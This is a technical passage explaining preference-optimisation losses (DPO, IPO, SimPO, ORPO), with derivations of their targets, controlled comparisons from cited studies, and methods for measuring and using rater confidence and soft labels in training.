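The two losses differ only by a constant when averaged over all pairs, even though the average of I for a given pair is p(y ≻ y′), which generally differs from w(y) − w(y′). If we expand both squares, the Δ² terms are identical, and the terms without Δ don't depend on the policy. It remains to show that Δ × I and Δ × (w(y) − w(y′)) have the same average.

Write d(y) for log(π(y)/πref(y)), so that Δ = d(y) − d(y′). With y fixed, the average of I is w(y). With y′ fixed, it is 1 − w(y′). Since y and y′ have the same distribution,

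average of Δ × I = average of d(y)w(y) − average of d(y)(1 − w(y)) = average of d(y)(2w(y) − 1)

Multiplying out (d(y) − d(y′))(w(y) − w(y′)) and averaging gives twice the average of d(y)w(y), minus twice the product of the averages of d(y) and w(y). The average win rate is one half, because every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the result is again the average of d(y)(2w(y) − 1).

The last step uses each record twice. Read forwards, the pair has a gap of Δ and a label of 1. Read backwards, it has a gap of −Δ and a label of 0. The average of the two losses is

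½[(Δ − 1/τ)² + Δ²] = (Δ − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²)

The final term is a constant, so the IPO loss for a pair is

(Δ − 1/(2τ))²

Training now regresses the gap onto a fixed target of 1/(2τ), which is 5 when τ is 0.1. The proof requires the two answers in a pair to be independent draws from the same distribution. A developer who pairs the best of several answers with a random one breaks this condition. The target for each pair stays the same, but the trained policy may no longer be the one that best trades off win rate against KL.

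### Two answers, then three

Azar and colleagues work through a case with two possible answers, where every rater prefers y1 and both πref and μ give each answer a probability of one half. Half the time y1 meets a copy of itself, which counts as an even match, and half the time it meets y2 and wins. Its win rate is therefore 0.75, and that of y2 is 0.25. The best policy gives y1 a probability of

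exp(0.75/τ) / (exp(0.75/τ) + exp(0.25/τ)) = σ(1/(2τ))

This probability is 51% when τ is 10, 62% when τ is 1 and 99.3% when τ is 0.1. DPO gives y1 a probability of 100% in all three cases.

IPO's targets conflict on the three-answer dataset D1, in which y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3 and y1 beats y3. The target is 1/(2τ) for all three gaps, but the gap between y1 and y3 must equal the sum of the other two. With τ at 1, the best compromise is 0.33 for each of the two smaller gaps and 0.67 for the larger one. Starting from a uniform reference model, the policy gives y1, y2 and y3 probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23%. No pair hits its target, but the regression still recovers the policy that the theory calls for. The win rates are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6, which also puts neighbouring answers one third apart.

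### Where each loss stops pushing

For a soft label p, DPO's target is log(p/(1−p))/β. To compare how far another loss moves the policy with a hard label, we can find the p that gives DPO the same target. IPO's target with τ = β is 1/(2β), which corresponds to log-odds of 0.5, so p is σ(0.5), or 62%. The hinge loss is flat from 1/β onwards, which corresponds to a p of σ(1), or 73%.

| Loss for a hard label | Gap where it stops pushing | Gap at β = τ = 0.1 | Equivalent DPO soft label |
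|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | none | 1 |
| IPO | 1/(2τ) | 5 | 0.62 |
| Hinge | 1/β | 10 | 0.73 |

The strength parameter β cancels, so the equivalent labels don't depend on it. These labels are surprisingly modest. If all ten raters prefer the short necklace answer, IPO's target gap is 5, while the target for DPO with a soft label of 0.7 is 8.47. A smaller τ can move the policy further under IPO, but the developer chooses τ.

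Published values of β for IPO aren't always comparable, because papers define β differently. The GPO version of the loss, (βΔ − 1)², has its minimum at Δ = 1/β, so it matches Azar and colleagues' loss only when β = 2τ. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) writes β for τ and keeps the target at 1/(2β). "IPO with β = 0.1" therefore means a target gap of 10 under the first definition and 5 under the second.

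### What the stopping point leaves out

Two losses with the same stopping point can train a policy very differently. The next table shows how hard each function in the GPO family pushes βΔ upwards, measured by the negative of the function's slope.

| Push on βΔ | βΔ = −3 | βΔ = 0 | βΔ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Squared (IPO) | 8 | 2 | −4 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 0 |

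The squared loss narrows a pair's gap when it exceeds the target, which is common in a real network because training on one pair also changes the gaps of others. This keeps the policy closer to the reference model, but some of the training then goes into narrowing gaps that already have the right sign. The hinge loss stops pushing on a pair once its gap exceeds the target. The push from the squared loss also grows without limit as a pair's ranking gets worse, so a wrongly labelled pair can have a large influence.

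Near the reference model, the smooth losses behave similarly. Tang and colleagues approximate f around zero by a quadratic and find that this approximation matches the squared loss with β multiplied by |f″(0)/f′(0)|, which is one half for the logistic function. DPO with β at 0.1 therefore starts out like the squared loss with a target gap of 20, but the two losses diverge as the gap widens.

The quadratic term restrains the policy by penalising the squared gap on pairs in the dataset, whereas the gradient of the KL penalty corresponds to squared gaps on pairs that the policy generates. A finite target for every recorded pair therefore doesn't guarantee a small KL. When Tang and colleagues trained summarisation models with the squared loss, the quadratic term and the KL rose together at large β but were only loosely related at small β.

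### SimPO and ORPO

The reference model takes up memory, and two well-known methods do without it. SimPO (simple preference optimisation) divides each answer's log-probability by its length in tokens, |y|, and compares the averages. Its loss is

−log σ( β × [log π(y1)/|y1| − log π(y2)/|y2|] − γ )

Dividing each answer's log-probability by its length in tokens offsets the disadvantage of long answers, as the reference model does in DPO. Suppose the two necklace answers are 70 and 470 tokens long, with log-probabilities of −49 and −296 under the policy. Their averages are −0.70 and −0.63 per token, so the preferred short answer has a slightly lower average.

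The extra parameter, γ, is a target margin that is the same for every pair. *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (2025) uses SimPO with β at 2 and γ at 1, following a recommended γ/β ratio of about 0.5. A pair reaches the margin when the preferred answer's average log-probability per token is 0.5 higher than the other answer's, which makes its tokens typically 1.65 times as probable.

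Training doesn't stop at this margin, so "target" is a misleading word for it. The expression inside the sigmoid is 0 there, so the gradient's weight is 0.5, the same as at the start of a DPO run. A hard label therefore has no finite optimum in SimPO either, and γ makes the policy move further before the gradient becomes small. With these settings, a soft label of 0.7 would put the optimum at a per-token gap of 0.92. A label of 0.5, which records a tie, would still put it at a gap of 0.5 in favour of whichever answer came first.

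SimPO's β is on a different scale from DPO's. *Pre-DPO* (2025) searched β values from 0.005 to 1 for DPO and from 2 to 2.5 for SimPO. For two answers of 400 tokens, a SimPO β of 2 multiplies the total log-probabilities by 2/400, or 0.005, the bottom of the DPO range. SimPO's loss doesn't include the starting model, so only the learning rate and the length of training keep the policy near it.

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) replaces the reference model with a supervised term. Let π̄(y) be the probability of an answer's typical token, the geometric mean over the answer. The loss is

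−log π̄(y1) − λ log σ( log[π̄(y1)/(1 − π̄(y1))] − log[π̄(y2)/(1 − π̄(y2))] )

The first term of ORPO's loss is ordinary supervised training on the preferred answer. The second compares the odds of the two answers, and λ sets its weight. A developer can apply ORPO directly to a base model and skip the separate supervised fine-tuning stage. The gap in log-odds can grow without limit, so with a hard label the second term, like DPO's loss, never stops pushing the gap wider.

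Gorbatovski and colleagues noticed that the second term, when written out, already contains −log π̄(y1), so the first might be redundant. They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with UltraFeedback, where the original one-stage ORPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2. Fine-tuning the model first and then training on the second term alone raised this to 24.1%, against 23.4% for DPO, so most of ORPO's apparent weakness came from its training schedule. In a further setup, putting a β in the odds comparison and tuning it added another 3.5 points.

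### Controlled comparisons

Papers that introduce a loss usually report that it beats DPO, but they often tune the new method more carefully than the old one. In 2024, Tang and colleagues ran one of the earlier controlled tests. They had an 11-billion-parameter preference model relabel a summarisation dataset, trained small T5 policies on it with each loss at many values of β, and used the same preference model as the judge. For every loss, the win rate first rose and then fell as the policy's KL divergence from its starting point grew. The peaks were about equally high and came at about the same KL, but the squared losses reached them with β near 1 and most of the others with β near 10.

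In a broader and more recent comparison, Gorbatovski and colleagues tested eight losses from the same supervised starting model, tuning each over at least six values of β and four learning rates. On Reddit summaries written by Llama 3.2 3B, the win rates were 91.2% for DPO, 91.4% for IPO, 91.6% for SimPO and 90.2% for ORPO. With Llama 3.1 8B and more varied tasks, models trained with these four losses scored between 19.0% and 21.5% on ArenaHard, another test of instruction following, with uncertainties of about two points either way. With Mistral 7B, IPO came first on AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled measure and SimPO came first on ArenaHard.

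Gorbatovski and colleagues did find one difference that mattered, between pairwise and pointwise losses. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, because they depend on the gap between the two answers' scores. The other four are pointwise, because they push the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down separately. With the 8B model on ArenaHard, the pointwise losses scored between 13.5% and 17.3%, and every pairwise loss scored higher. The two groups were indistinguishable on the easy summarisation task, and the 3B model's results on the harder tasks were mixed. The researchers suspect that pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity on shifting all the scores for a prompt up or down, which doesn't change the ranking.

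Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, report a result that seems to contradict this picture. They trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using the logistic or the squared function, and used Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare its summaries with the starting model's. Both versions improved at a similar rate at first. After about 2,000 steps the logistic version began to collapse, while the squared version stayed near its peak. At the end of training the average gap was 73 for the logistic version (DPO) and about 5 for the squared version. With β at 0.1, a soft label of 0.9993 would have produced the same gap as the logistic version's.

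Agarwal and colleagues argue that very different policies can have almost the same DPO loss because the logistic function has little curvature at large gaps. At a gap of 73, the loss on a pair is about 0.0007, and widening the gap by another 10 lowers it by only 0.0004. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, so a policy with a nearly minimal loss must have nearly the right gaps. Their theorem bounds the KL divergence between the ideal policy and the trained one, and the bound loosens as the curvature shrinks.

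The explanation is convincing, but the experiment is better evidence about long training than about the best result each loss can achieve. A developer who evaluated checkpoints could have stopped the DPO run near its peak. Agarwal and colleagues also tried only three values of β, the largest being 1, while Tang and colleagues' logistic runs peaked at a β of about 10. The squared loss was much less sensitive to β, which is an advantage for anyone who can't test many values. Dropping the reference model made the squared loss perform slightly but consistently worse.

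In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) compared the choice of loss with other decisions. They treated a large reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, as the true judge, so they could measure exactly what each method was meant to improve. They started from fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and 70B. Two of the losses had the same target, the judge's own reward gap, but used different functions to approach it. They did not test IPO.

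| Win rate against the starting model (%) | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5 | 81.7 |
| SimPO | 71.6 | 79.6 |
| Cross-entropy towards the judge's reward gap | 69.1 | 78.7 |
| Squared loss towards the judge's reward gap | 63.3 | 72.1 |
| Cross-entropy, fresh answers scored by the judge | 78.6 | 85.7 |
| Cross-entropy, fresh answers scored by a learned reward model | 57.3 | 52.9 |

DPO and SimPO performed similarly, and neither did better at both sizes. The squared loss did about six points worse than cross-entropy, the opposite of what we would expect from the curvature argument. This may be because the squared loss is highly sensitive to pairs with very large reward gaps, though Sun and colleagues didn't test this.

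The last two rows show much larger effects. Training on answers the current policy had just written raised the win rate well above any result from a fixed dataset, provided the true judge scored them. These runs used four answers per prompt instead of two, but the extra answers made little difference on a fixed dataset. When Sun and colleagues replaced the judge with a reward model trained on the preference pairs, the 70B model barely improved on its starting point.

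In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), SimPO raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model by 5.2 points over 11 benchmarks, about one point less than DPO did on the same data. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert advises readers to change the data before the loss, and warns that SimPO and ORPO are more sensitive to the learning rate.

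The choice among DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO therefore matters little for a developer who can tune β and the learning rate and stop training in time. Better data or a better judge is likely to help more. Without such tuning, IPO's finite target is a useful safeguard. This advice is based on models from 2024 or earlier and on datasets that record one winner per pair. None of the comparisons varied how divided the raters were, so they don't establish which loss works best when, for example, raters split seven to three.

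## What does a hard label leave out, and can confidence be measured?

Suppose that raters split six to four on a pair of responses and the developer records only one bit. If that bit is the vote of one rater picked at random, it is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the share of raters who prefer a given response. Recording the majority's verdict reduces the noise but introduces bias, because it treats a 60% preference as if it were unanimous. More data averages out the noise but does not remove the bias.

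### The cost of single votes is noise

As shown earlier, the cross-entropy on single votes averages out to the loss for a soft label equal to the true proportion. The single-vote and soft-label losses therefore have the same target for the six-to-four pair, a gap of 4.05 at β = 0.1.

Individual votes are far noisier than the proportion, though. At the start of training the policy predicts 0.5, and the derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is the prediction minus the label. A soft label of 0.6 gives −0.1 every time. Single votes give −0.5 six times in ten and +0.5 the other four, which also averages −0.1, but with a standard deviation of 0.49. Averaging 24 votes reduces the standard error to 0.1, the same size as the average derivative, and averaging 96 halves it to 0.05.

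Those votes can come from 96 different pairs, as long as the model treats the pairs as similar. If it memorises each pair separately, it doesn't average the votes, and each vote has an infinite target.

This raises a practical question about annotation budgets: is it better to buy ten votes on each of 5,000 pairs or one vote on each of 50,000? Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, compared the two while training AI judges to predict the share of raters who prefer an answer. With single votes, each recorded as a number I that is 1 or 0, they rewarded a judge that stated a probability q by

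1 − (q − I)²

The average of this reward has the derivative 2(p − q), so it peaks when the judge's stated share q equals the true share p, even though the judge is trained only on single votes. This training gave a lower mean squared error than supervised training on the observed share of ten votes per pair, with 0.076 against 0.097 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.089 against 0.114 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

Li and colleagues credit the greater variety of prompts, which is plausible, but the two groups also differed in training method. For Qwen, a logarithmic reward on the same single votes did slightly worse than the ten-vote labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash simulated the raters by playing randomly chosen personas.

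### A majority vote moves the target

Now suppose many similar pairs each have a true share of 60%, and the developer records the majority verdict of a randomly drawn panel.

| Raters per pair | Labels favouring y1 | Target gap at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 4.05 |
| 3 | 65% | 6.1 |
| 9 | 73% | 10.1 |
| 101 | 98% | 38 |

Hiring more raters makes the labels more consistent but the target less accurate. Thresholding a score is the limiting case. If an AI judge gives y1 a probability of 0.6 on all of these pairs, thresholding labels every pair 1 and makes the target infinite.

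Majority labels identify the more popular answer more reliably than single votes, and a developer who only wants the model to give that answer may not mind the distortion. But with 101 raters, pairs that split 60/40 and pairs that split 90/10 get almost the same labels, so the model can't learn from those labels to favor the popular answer more strongly in the 90/10 pairs.

### Finer labels

Many raters already report how strongly they prefer one response to another. According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the Llama team collected preferences at four levels of strength, then treated the top two levels as identical and discarded data from the other two. Liu, Pan and colleagues study what a developer gains by keeping such labels.

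The label is a number Z between 0 and 1, and its scale can be {0, 1}, {0, 0.5, 1} if ties are allowed, or something finer. The only assumption is that Z is unbiased, which means that its average over raters equals p. A random rater's vote satisfies this, but a nine-person majority vote doesn't, since its average is 0.73 when p is 0.6.

Any two unbiased scales have the same expected loss for every possible reward model, because cross-entropy is linear in the label. The choice of scale would therefore make no difference with unlimited data, but a finer scale helps when data is limited because it reduces noise. For example, if a pair has a true share of 0.8 and raters use only the two nearest values on the scale, the variance of the label is 0.16 on the scale {0, 1}. Adding 0.5 to the scale lowers the variance to 0.06, and also adding 0.25 and 0.75 lowers it to 0.01.

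The proof treats a coarse label as a fine label with extra noise. Replacing every 0.5 with a fair coin toss turns a three-level label into a binary one with the same average. Liu and colleagues show that removing such noise never raises the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit random labels. A lower complexity gives a tighter bound on how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. The result covers DPO as well as reward models.

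Liu and colleagues defend the assumption by appeal to the wisdom of crowds. In a competition that Francis Galton described in 1907, 787 people guessed the weight of an ox, and their guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true weight. But those people were all estimating the same quantity, whereas a rater who ticks "slightly better" is usually describing the size of a difference, not the share of people who would see it. For the two answers that differ only by a typo, an unbiased label must always be 1, but raters who honestly tick "slightly better" would produce 0.75. Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would agree. The label would then refer to the right quantity, but raters would have to predict other people's opinions instead of giving their own, and Liu and colleagues don't test whether they can.

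The experiments avoid this difficulty by simulating the labels. A 27-billion-parameter reward model supplied a "true" probability for each pair, and the researchers used that probability to generate labels that were unbiased by construction. They then trained small reward models on each kind of label and measured the models' accuracy on RewardBench, a set of comparisons outside the training data.

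| RewardBench accuracy (%) | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 81.9 | 87.0 |
| Five levels | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Three levels | 80.2 | 85.8 |
| Two levels | 76.7 | 82.4 |

Most of the benefit came from allowing ties. On new pairs from the training distribution, the four kinds of label produced results within about half a point of each other, so the extra information mainly helped with unfamiliar material.

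In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues fixed the number of pairs and varied the proportion that were ties. This had a mixed effect on RewardBench accuracy and a much larger effect on confidence. Without ties, Gemma's cross-entropy against the true probabilities was 6.48, far worse than the 0.69 that a model would get by predicting 50% for every pair. With 25% ties, it was 0.60. The model trained without ties usually picked the right answer but was far too confident, which measuring accuracy alone would miss.

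### Learning what "slightly better" means

If the probability that corresponds to "slightly better" is unknown, a model can try to learn it. Older methods set a number by hand. Llama 2 subtracts a margin from the reward gap, for example 3 for the strongest preference and 0 for the weakest. Other methods multiply the loss by the preference strength, or convert each strength into a soft label such as 0.95 or 0.75.

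Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, use ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. They assume that a rater perceives the reward gap s plus some logistic noise, and reports the category in which the result falls. Thresholds separate the categories. For the seven categories in the HelpSteer data, from "much better" for one answer through a tie to "much better" for the other, there are six thresholds. If a and b are the lower and upper thresholds of a category, then

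P(category) = σ(b − s) − σ(a − s)

If the thresholds are at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, and s is 0.847 (the necklace gap), the model predicts that 24% of raters will call y1 slightly better, 24% will call it better and 10% will call it much better. It predicts that 21% will report a tie and 21% will favour y2.

The loss is the negative log probability of the category the rater chose. With these thresholds, the loss for "slightly better" is lowest at a gap of 1, halfway between 0.5 and 1.5, so a mild preference has a finite target without anyone choosing a soft label. "Much better" has no upper threshold, so its target is still infinite.

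Training adjusts the thresholds and the reward model together, so the problem of unlimited growth returns in another form. If every training pair already falls in the right category, scaling up all the rewards and thresholds by the same factor lowers the loss further. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this with a penalty on the squared thresholds. They also test a version with symmetric thresholds, so that "better" means the same whichever answer it favours, and this version usually performs best.

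The table compares symmetric learned thresholds with fixed margins. RM-Bench is another test of reward models.

| Accuracy (%) | RewardBench, margins | RewardBench, thresholds | RM-Bench, margins | RM-Bench, thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, HelpSteer2 | 80.2 | 84.3 | 65.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral 7B, HelpSteer2 | 74.9 | 77.9 | 60.7 | 64.7 |
| Zephyr 7B, HelpSteer2 | 76.8 | 76.8 | 62.5 | 63.7 |
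| Llama 3.1 8B, HelpSteer3 | 77.1 | 80.7 | 65.0 | 67.6 |
| Mistral 7B, HelpSteer3 | 72.7 | 74.9 | 62.0 | 60.1 |
| Zephyr 7B, HelpSteer3 | 70.7 | 76.4 | 60.9 | 61.5 |

Learned thresholds beat fixed margins by an average of about 3 points on RewardBench and 1 point on RM-Bench. The gain is worthwhile but not uniform, and the tables have no error bars. Multiplying the loss by the preference strength beat the learned thresholds in three of the six RewardBench comparisons. Hand-assigned soft labels did worse than the learned thresholds in five of the six, by 12 points in the worst case, which suggests that guessing the probabilities is risky.

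Learned thresholds can also compensate for a bias that raters share. When the researchers shifted labels by one level to simulate raters who consistently overstate or understate their preferences, RewardBench accuracy hardly changed, even when they shifted every label.

Two of the paper's other claims deserve less weight. It says the model predicts the strength of a preference to within one level about 85% of the time on held-out data, but its table for the 448-example test set shows 72.5%, with 29.7% exactly right. It also reports an average reward gap of 0.50 on pairs the model ranks wrongly, against 3.83 for ordinary Bradley–Terry training. The penalty on the thresholds may shrink all the rewards, so the two figures may not be on the same scale.

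### Counting votes and asking for strength

Confidences are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so among all pairs with a confidence of 0.7, 70% of raters' votes should go to y1. Calibrated confidences can still be wrong for individual pairs. If the true share of votes for y1 is 0.9 for half the pairs and 0.3 for the other half, a judge that assigns 0.6 to every pair is perfectly calibrated, even though it is off by 0.3 on each one.

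Repeated votes are the most direct way to measure p, but they are expensive. When the true share is 0.7, an estimate from ten votes has a standard error of 0.14, and six, seven or eight votes for y1 are all common. At β = 0.1, the corresponding targets are 4.05, 8.47 and 13.9. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 84 votes per pair. Counting votes also assumes that all raters are equally reliable, unless the developer estimates each rater's error rate.

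Asking raters how strongly they feel adds almost no work. The HelpSteer3 audit by Khorasani and colleagues is the most direct test of whether the answers predict agreement. They hid one rater's vote and, when the other raters agreed on a winner, checked whether the hidden vote matched. Agreement was 3.65 percentage points higher in the band with the strongest stated preferences than in the weakest (95% confidence interval 2.98 to 4.32). The result held in a separate, larger part of the data.

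The design makes agreement look higher than it is. Each pair has three votes, so a unanimous pair enters the calculation three times, once for each hidden vote. A pair that splits two to one enters only once, when the dissenter's vote is hidden. Only 1.6% of the hidden votes disagreed, but each of those 118 votes came from a different pair, so nearly 5% of the 2,467 pairs were split.

The dataset's filter, described earlier, also determines part of the result. It keeps disagreements only when the opposing ratings are all "slightly better", so every disagreement had to fall in the weakest band. The audit is consistent with preference strength predicting agreement, but it can't show how well, and it can't be used to turn "slightly better" into a probability.

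### Strength and noise in the same loss

Khorasani and colleagues use strength as a margin, not as a probability. Their method also estimates how noisy each prompt is. For a preference of strength k (1, 2 or 3), the main version of the loss is

−log σ( (βΔ − mk)/s )

where m is the margin per step of strength and s is the prompt's noise scale, the inverse of κ. An alternative version divides only βΔ by s. If mk is 2 and s is 2, the expression inside the sigmoid reaches zero at βΔ = 2 in the main version and at 4 in the alternative. As in SimPO, reaching the margin doesn't stop training, so the gap still has no finite target.

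Votes alone aren't enough to separate noise from the reward gap, but known margins sometimes are. Suppose a prompt has three answers and the margin is 1 for each of the pairs y1–y2, y2–y3 and y1–y3. The reward gaps must satisfy gap(1,2) + gap(2,3) = gap(1,3), but the margins don't, since 1 + 1 ≠ 1. That mismatch fixes the scale, provided the model's scores for the comparisons are known exactly. This almost never applies in practice, since only 12 of the 22,756 HelpSteer3 training prompts have comparisons that meet the condition.

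The method therefore pools information across prompts. The researchers divide the prompts into five groups and train five pilot policies, each on four of the groups. They record each pilot's margins on the group it hasn't seen and fit a small network that predicts the scale s from the prompt. The scale must lie between 0.5 and 2, and it tends to be large where the pilots' margins fell short of those implied by the raters' preference strength. The shortfall could equally come from inconsistent raters or from a task that was hard for the pilot, and Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell these causes apart.

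The best results came from a version that also divides each answer's log-ratio by the answer's length. In the experiments, Llama 3.1 8B was trained on HelpSteer3, and a Skywork reward model was used to compare each policy's answers with those of a DPO policy.

| Win rate against DPO, 800 prompts (%) | |
|---|---|
| Fixed margins | 54.8 |
| Margins and noise scale | 55.8 |
| SimPO | 58.9 |
| Margins and length normalisation | 56.6 |
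| Margins, noise scale and length normalisation | 65.3 |

On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the full method had a length-controlled win rate of 21.6%, compared with 17.8% without the noise scale and 16.4% for DPO. The noise scale helped a lot with length normalisation and very little without it. This may be because differences in answer length can distort the fitted scale, as the researchers show.

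These results come from one training seed, and not all the baselines were well tuned. β-DPO won only 8.7% of comparisons, and its answers were more than twice as long as DPO's, which suggests poor settings. The five pilots also require extra compute. The method seems useful, but its success doesn't establish that s measures rater noise.

### An AI judge's probabilities

A language model can easily supply a confidence for every pair. The developer shows it both answers, labelled A and B, asks which is better, and reads the probabilities it gives to the tokens "A" and "B". Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) used this method to replace human judgements of harmlessness. Training on the probabilities gave much better results than rounding them to 0 or 1, although the paper supports this only with qualitative observations. The probabilities were also reasonably well calibrated on questions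 with one accepted answer, meaning that they roughly matched how often the model was right. This test did not check whether a probability of 0.7 meant that seven people in ten would agree.

Letting the judge reason before answering made its probabilities less useful as a measure of confidence. By the end of its reasoning, the model had usually committed to A or B and gave that letter a probability close to 1. The researchers limited the labels to between 20% and 80%, which helped slightly, and then to between 40% and 60%, which helped more. At β = 0.1, the tighter limit caps the target gap at about 4. Because nearly every label ends up at one of the two limits, this method restrains training but doesn't measure confidence.

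Li and colleagues ran a broader test in 2025. In the next table, calibration error is the average difference between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Typical error is the root-mean-square difference between the judge's probability and the share of votes on the same pair.

| | Gemma-2-9B, calibration error | Gemma-2-9B, typical error | Qwen-2.5-7B, calibration error | Qwen-2.5-7B, typical error |
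|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Share of 30 sampled verdicts | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Confidence stated after reasoning | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Token probabilities, rescaled | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Judge trained on single votes | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Sampling a judge model 30 times is no substitute for asking 30 people, because all the samples come from the same model. Rescaling the judge's confidence takes little work and is surprisingly effective. It divides the log-odds of every judgement by one number, T, chosen on a small labelled set, which has the same effect on the target gap as multiplying β by T. Even the trained judges' estimates of the share of people who prefer a response were off by about 0.3 on a given pair, but part of that error comes from estimating the true share with only ten votes.

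The probabilities also depend on the order of the answers. When Li and colleagues swapped A and B, Qwen's token probabilities favoured the same answer in only 65% of pairs. The probabilities given to the second answer in each order should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.34 on average. For example, Qwen might give one answer 0.70 when it comes second, and the other answer 0.64 when the order is reversed. Averaging over both orders gives the answer that had 0.70 a probability of 0.53, which lowers the target at β = 0.1 from 8.5 to 1.2.

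All these errors are measured against Gemini's simulated personas. On PandaLM, which has votes from three human experts, Li and colleagues tested only whether the judge matched the majority. Most newer work has the same limitation. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 between GPT-5.4 and the human majority and 0.59 for GPT-5.5, compared with 0.72 between human experts. Judges are getting better at picking the winner, but kappa doesn't measure their probabilities.

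*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) found that people comparing the persuasiveness of two arguments agreed with each other only 56% of the time, while an AI judge matched the majority 72% of the time. Part of this gap arises because a majority is easier to match than an individual. If raters split in the same proportion on every pair, 56% agreement would mean that one person matches the majority about 67% of the time. The judge's choices correlated with the share of people who preferred an argument (r = 0.49), so they contain some information about p, but a correlation can't establish calibration.

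In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns advertising in chatbot answers, a majority vote of eight untrained judges recovered human preferences less well than a single 8-billion-parameter judge trained on those preferences. The eight judges share many of their errors, so a six-to-two split among them is not evidence that 75% of people would agree. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) adjusts a judge's scores to match the overall distribution of human scores. This could correct a judge that is generally too generous, but it doesn't ensure that the score for any particular pair is right.

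A developer who wants to use a judge's probabilities as soft labels should therefore average them over both orders of the two responses, then rescale them against a sample of repeated human votes. None of these studies shows that when an off-the-shelf judge gives a response a probability of 0.7, seven in ten people would prefer it.

### Who disagrees, and why

Even an exact p is an average over people and circumstances that the label doesn't identify. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the model, including who the rater is, which instructions they followed and what they knew.

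The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college and could mention the Pell Grant, a form of US government aid for students from low-income families. In this example, 80% of the users who give feedback have high incomes and would rather read about something else, while the other 20% need the information. The correct soft label for an answer that mentions the grant is therefore 0.2. With β = 0.1, DPO would make that answer about a million times less likely, relative to the alternative, than it is under the reference model. This outcome is bad for the students who depend on the grant, even though the label is accurate.

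The value of p leaves out how much each student gains or loses. With invented values, if mentioning the grant harms each high-income student by 1 unit and benefits each low-income student by 20, the average benefit is +3.2. If it benefits each low-income student by only 2, the average is −0.4. The votes are identical in both cases, so no method that uses only votes can determine which answer does more good on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general version of this result, which holds even with unlimited comparisons.

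Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, even with hidden context, ordinary preference learning ranks answers by their average win rate if the data compare all pairs equally often. This average, which voting theorists call the Borda count, equals an answer's average percentile across people's individual rankings. A student who can't afford college without the grant can therefore do no more for an answer than rank it first. The rule also has a merit, because it limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, and they warn that catering to such people could be dangerous. When hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, the ranking by win rate matches the ranking by average benefit.

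Their proposed method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of rewards. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, s, and predicts that a rater prefers y1 with probability

Φ( (μ1 − μ2)/√(s1² + s2²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve similar to the sigmoid. A large s means that an answer's value depends heavily on something the model can't see. One comparison can't reveal this, but a pattern across many can. A divisive answer loses to some mediocre rivals and beats some excellent ones.

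They tested the method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, where raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They trained on the combined data without indicating which criterion applied to each pair. The text could explain 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data and 53% for the two together. The drop correctly indicates that the combined data is missing information.

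The estimated range can also help a reward model favor harmful answers less often. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. This fell to 13% with a model that spreads probability over a fixed set of reward values and scores each answer by the bottom 1% of its estimated range. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68% to 66%. Without this scoring rule, the same model scored the harmful answer higher 32% of the time, so estimating the range was not enough by itself.

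These 2023 tests evaluated reward models, not trained chatbots, and the researchers already knew the hidden context. A wide range shows that an answer is divisive or that raters judged it erratically, but it doesn't show which, or identify the people on each side. A cautious score could even make matters worse in the Pell Grant example. If most students mildly dislike an answer that mentions the grant and a few badly need it, the answer has a wide range with a poor lower end, so the score would count against it. To find out that low-income students want the grant mentioned, the developer has to record who cast each vote or ask voters for their reasons.

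## How can soft labels be built into the loss?

A developer with a reliable estimate of p still has to decide where to put it in the loss. The estimate can replace the 1 in the cross-entropy, move the target of a squared loss, or either shrink or shift the margin. These choices can produce very different policies when raters are divided. The comparison below uses the necklace pair, where seven in ten raters prefer the short answer, y1, with β set to 0.1.

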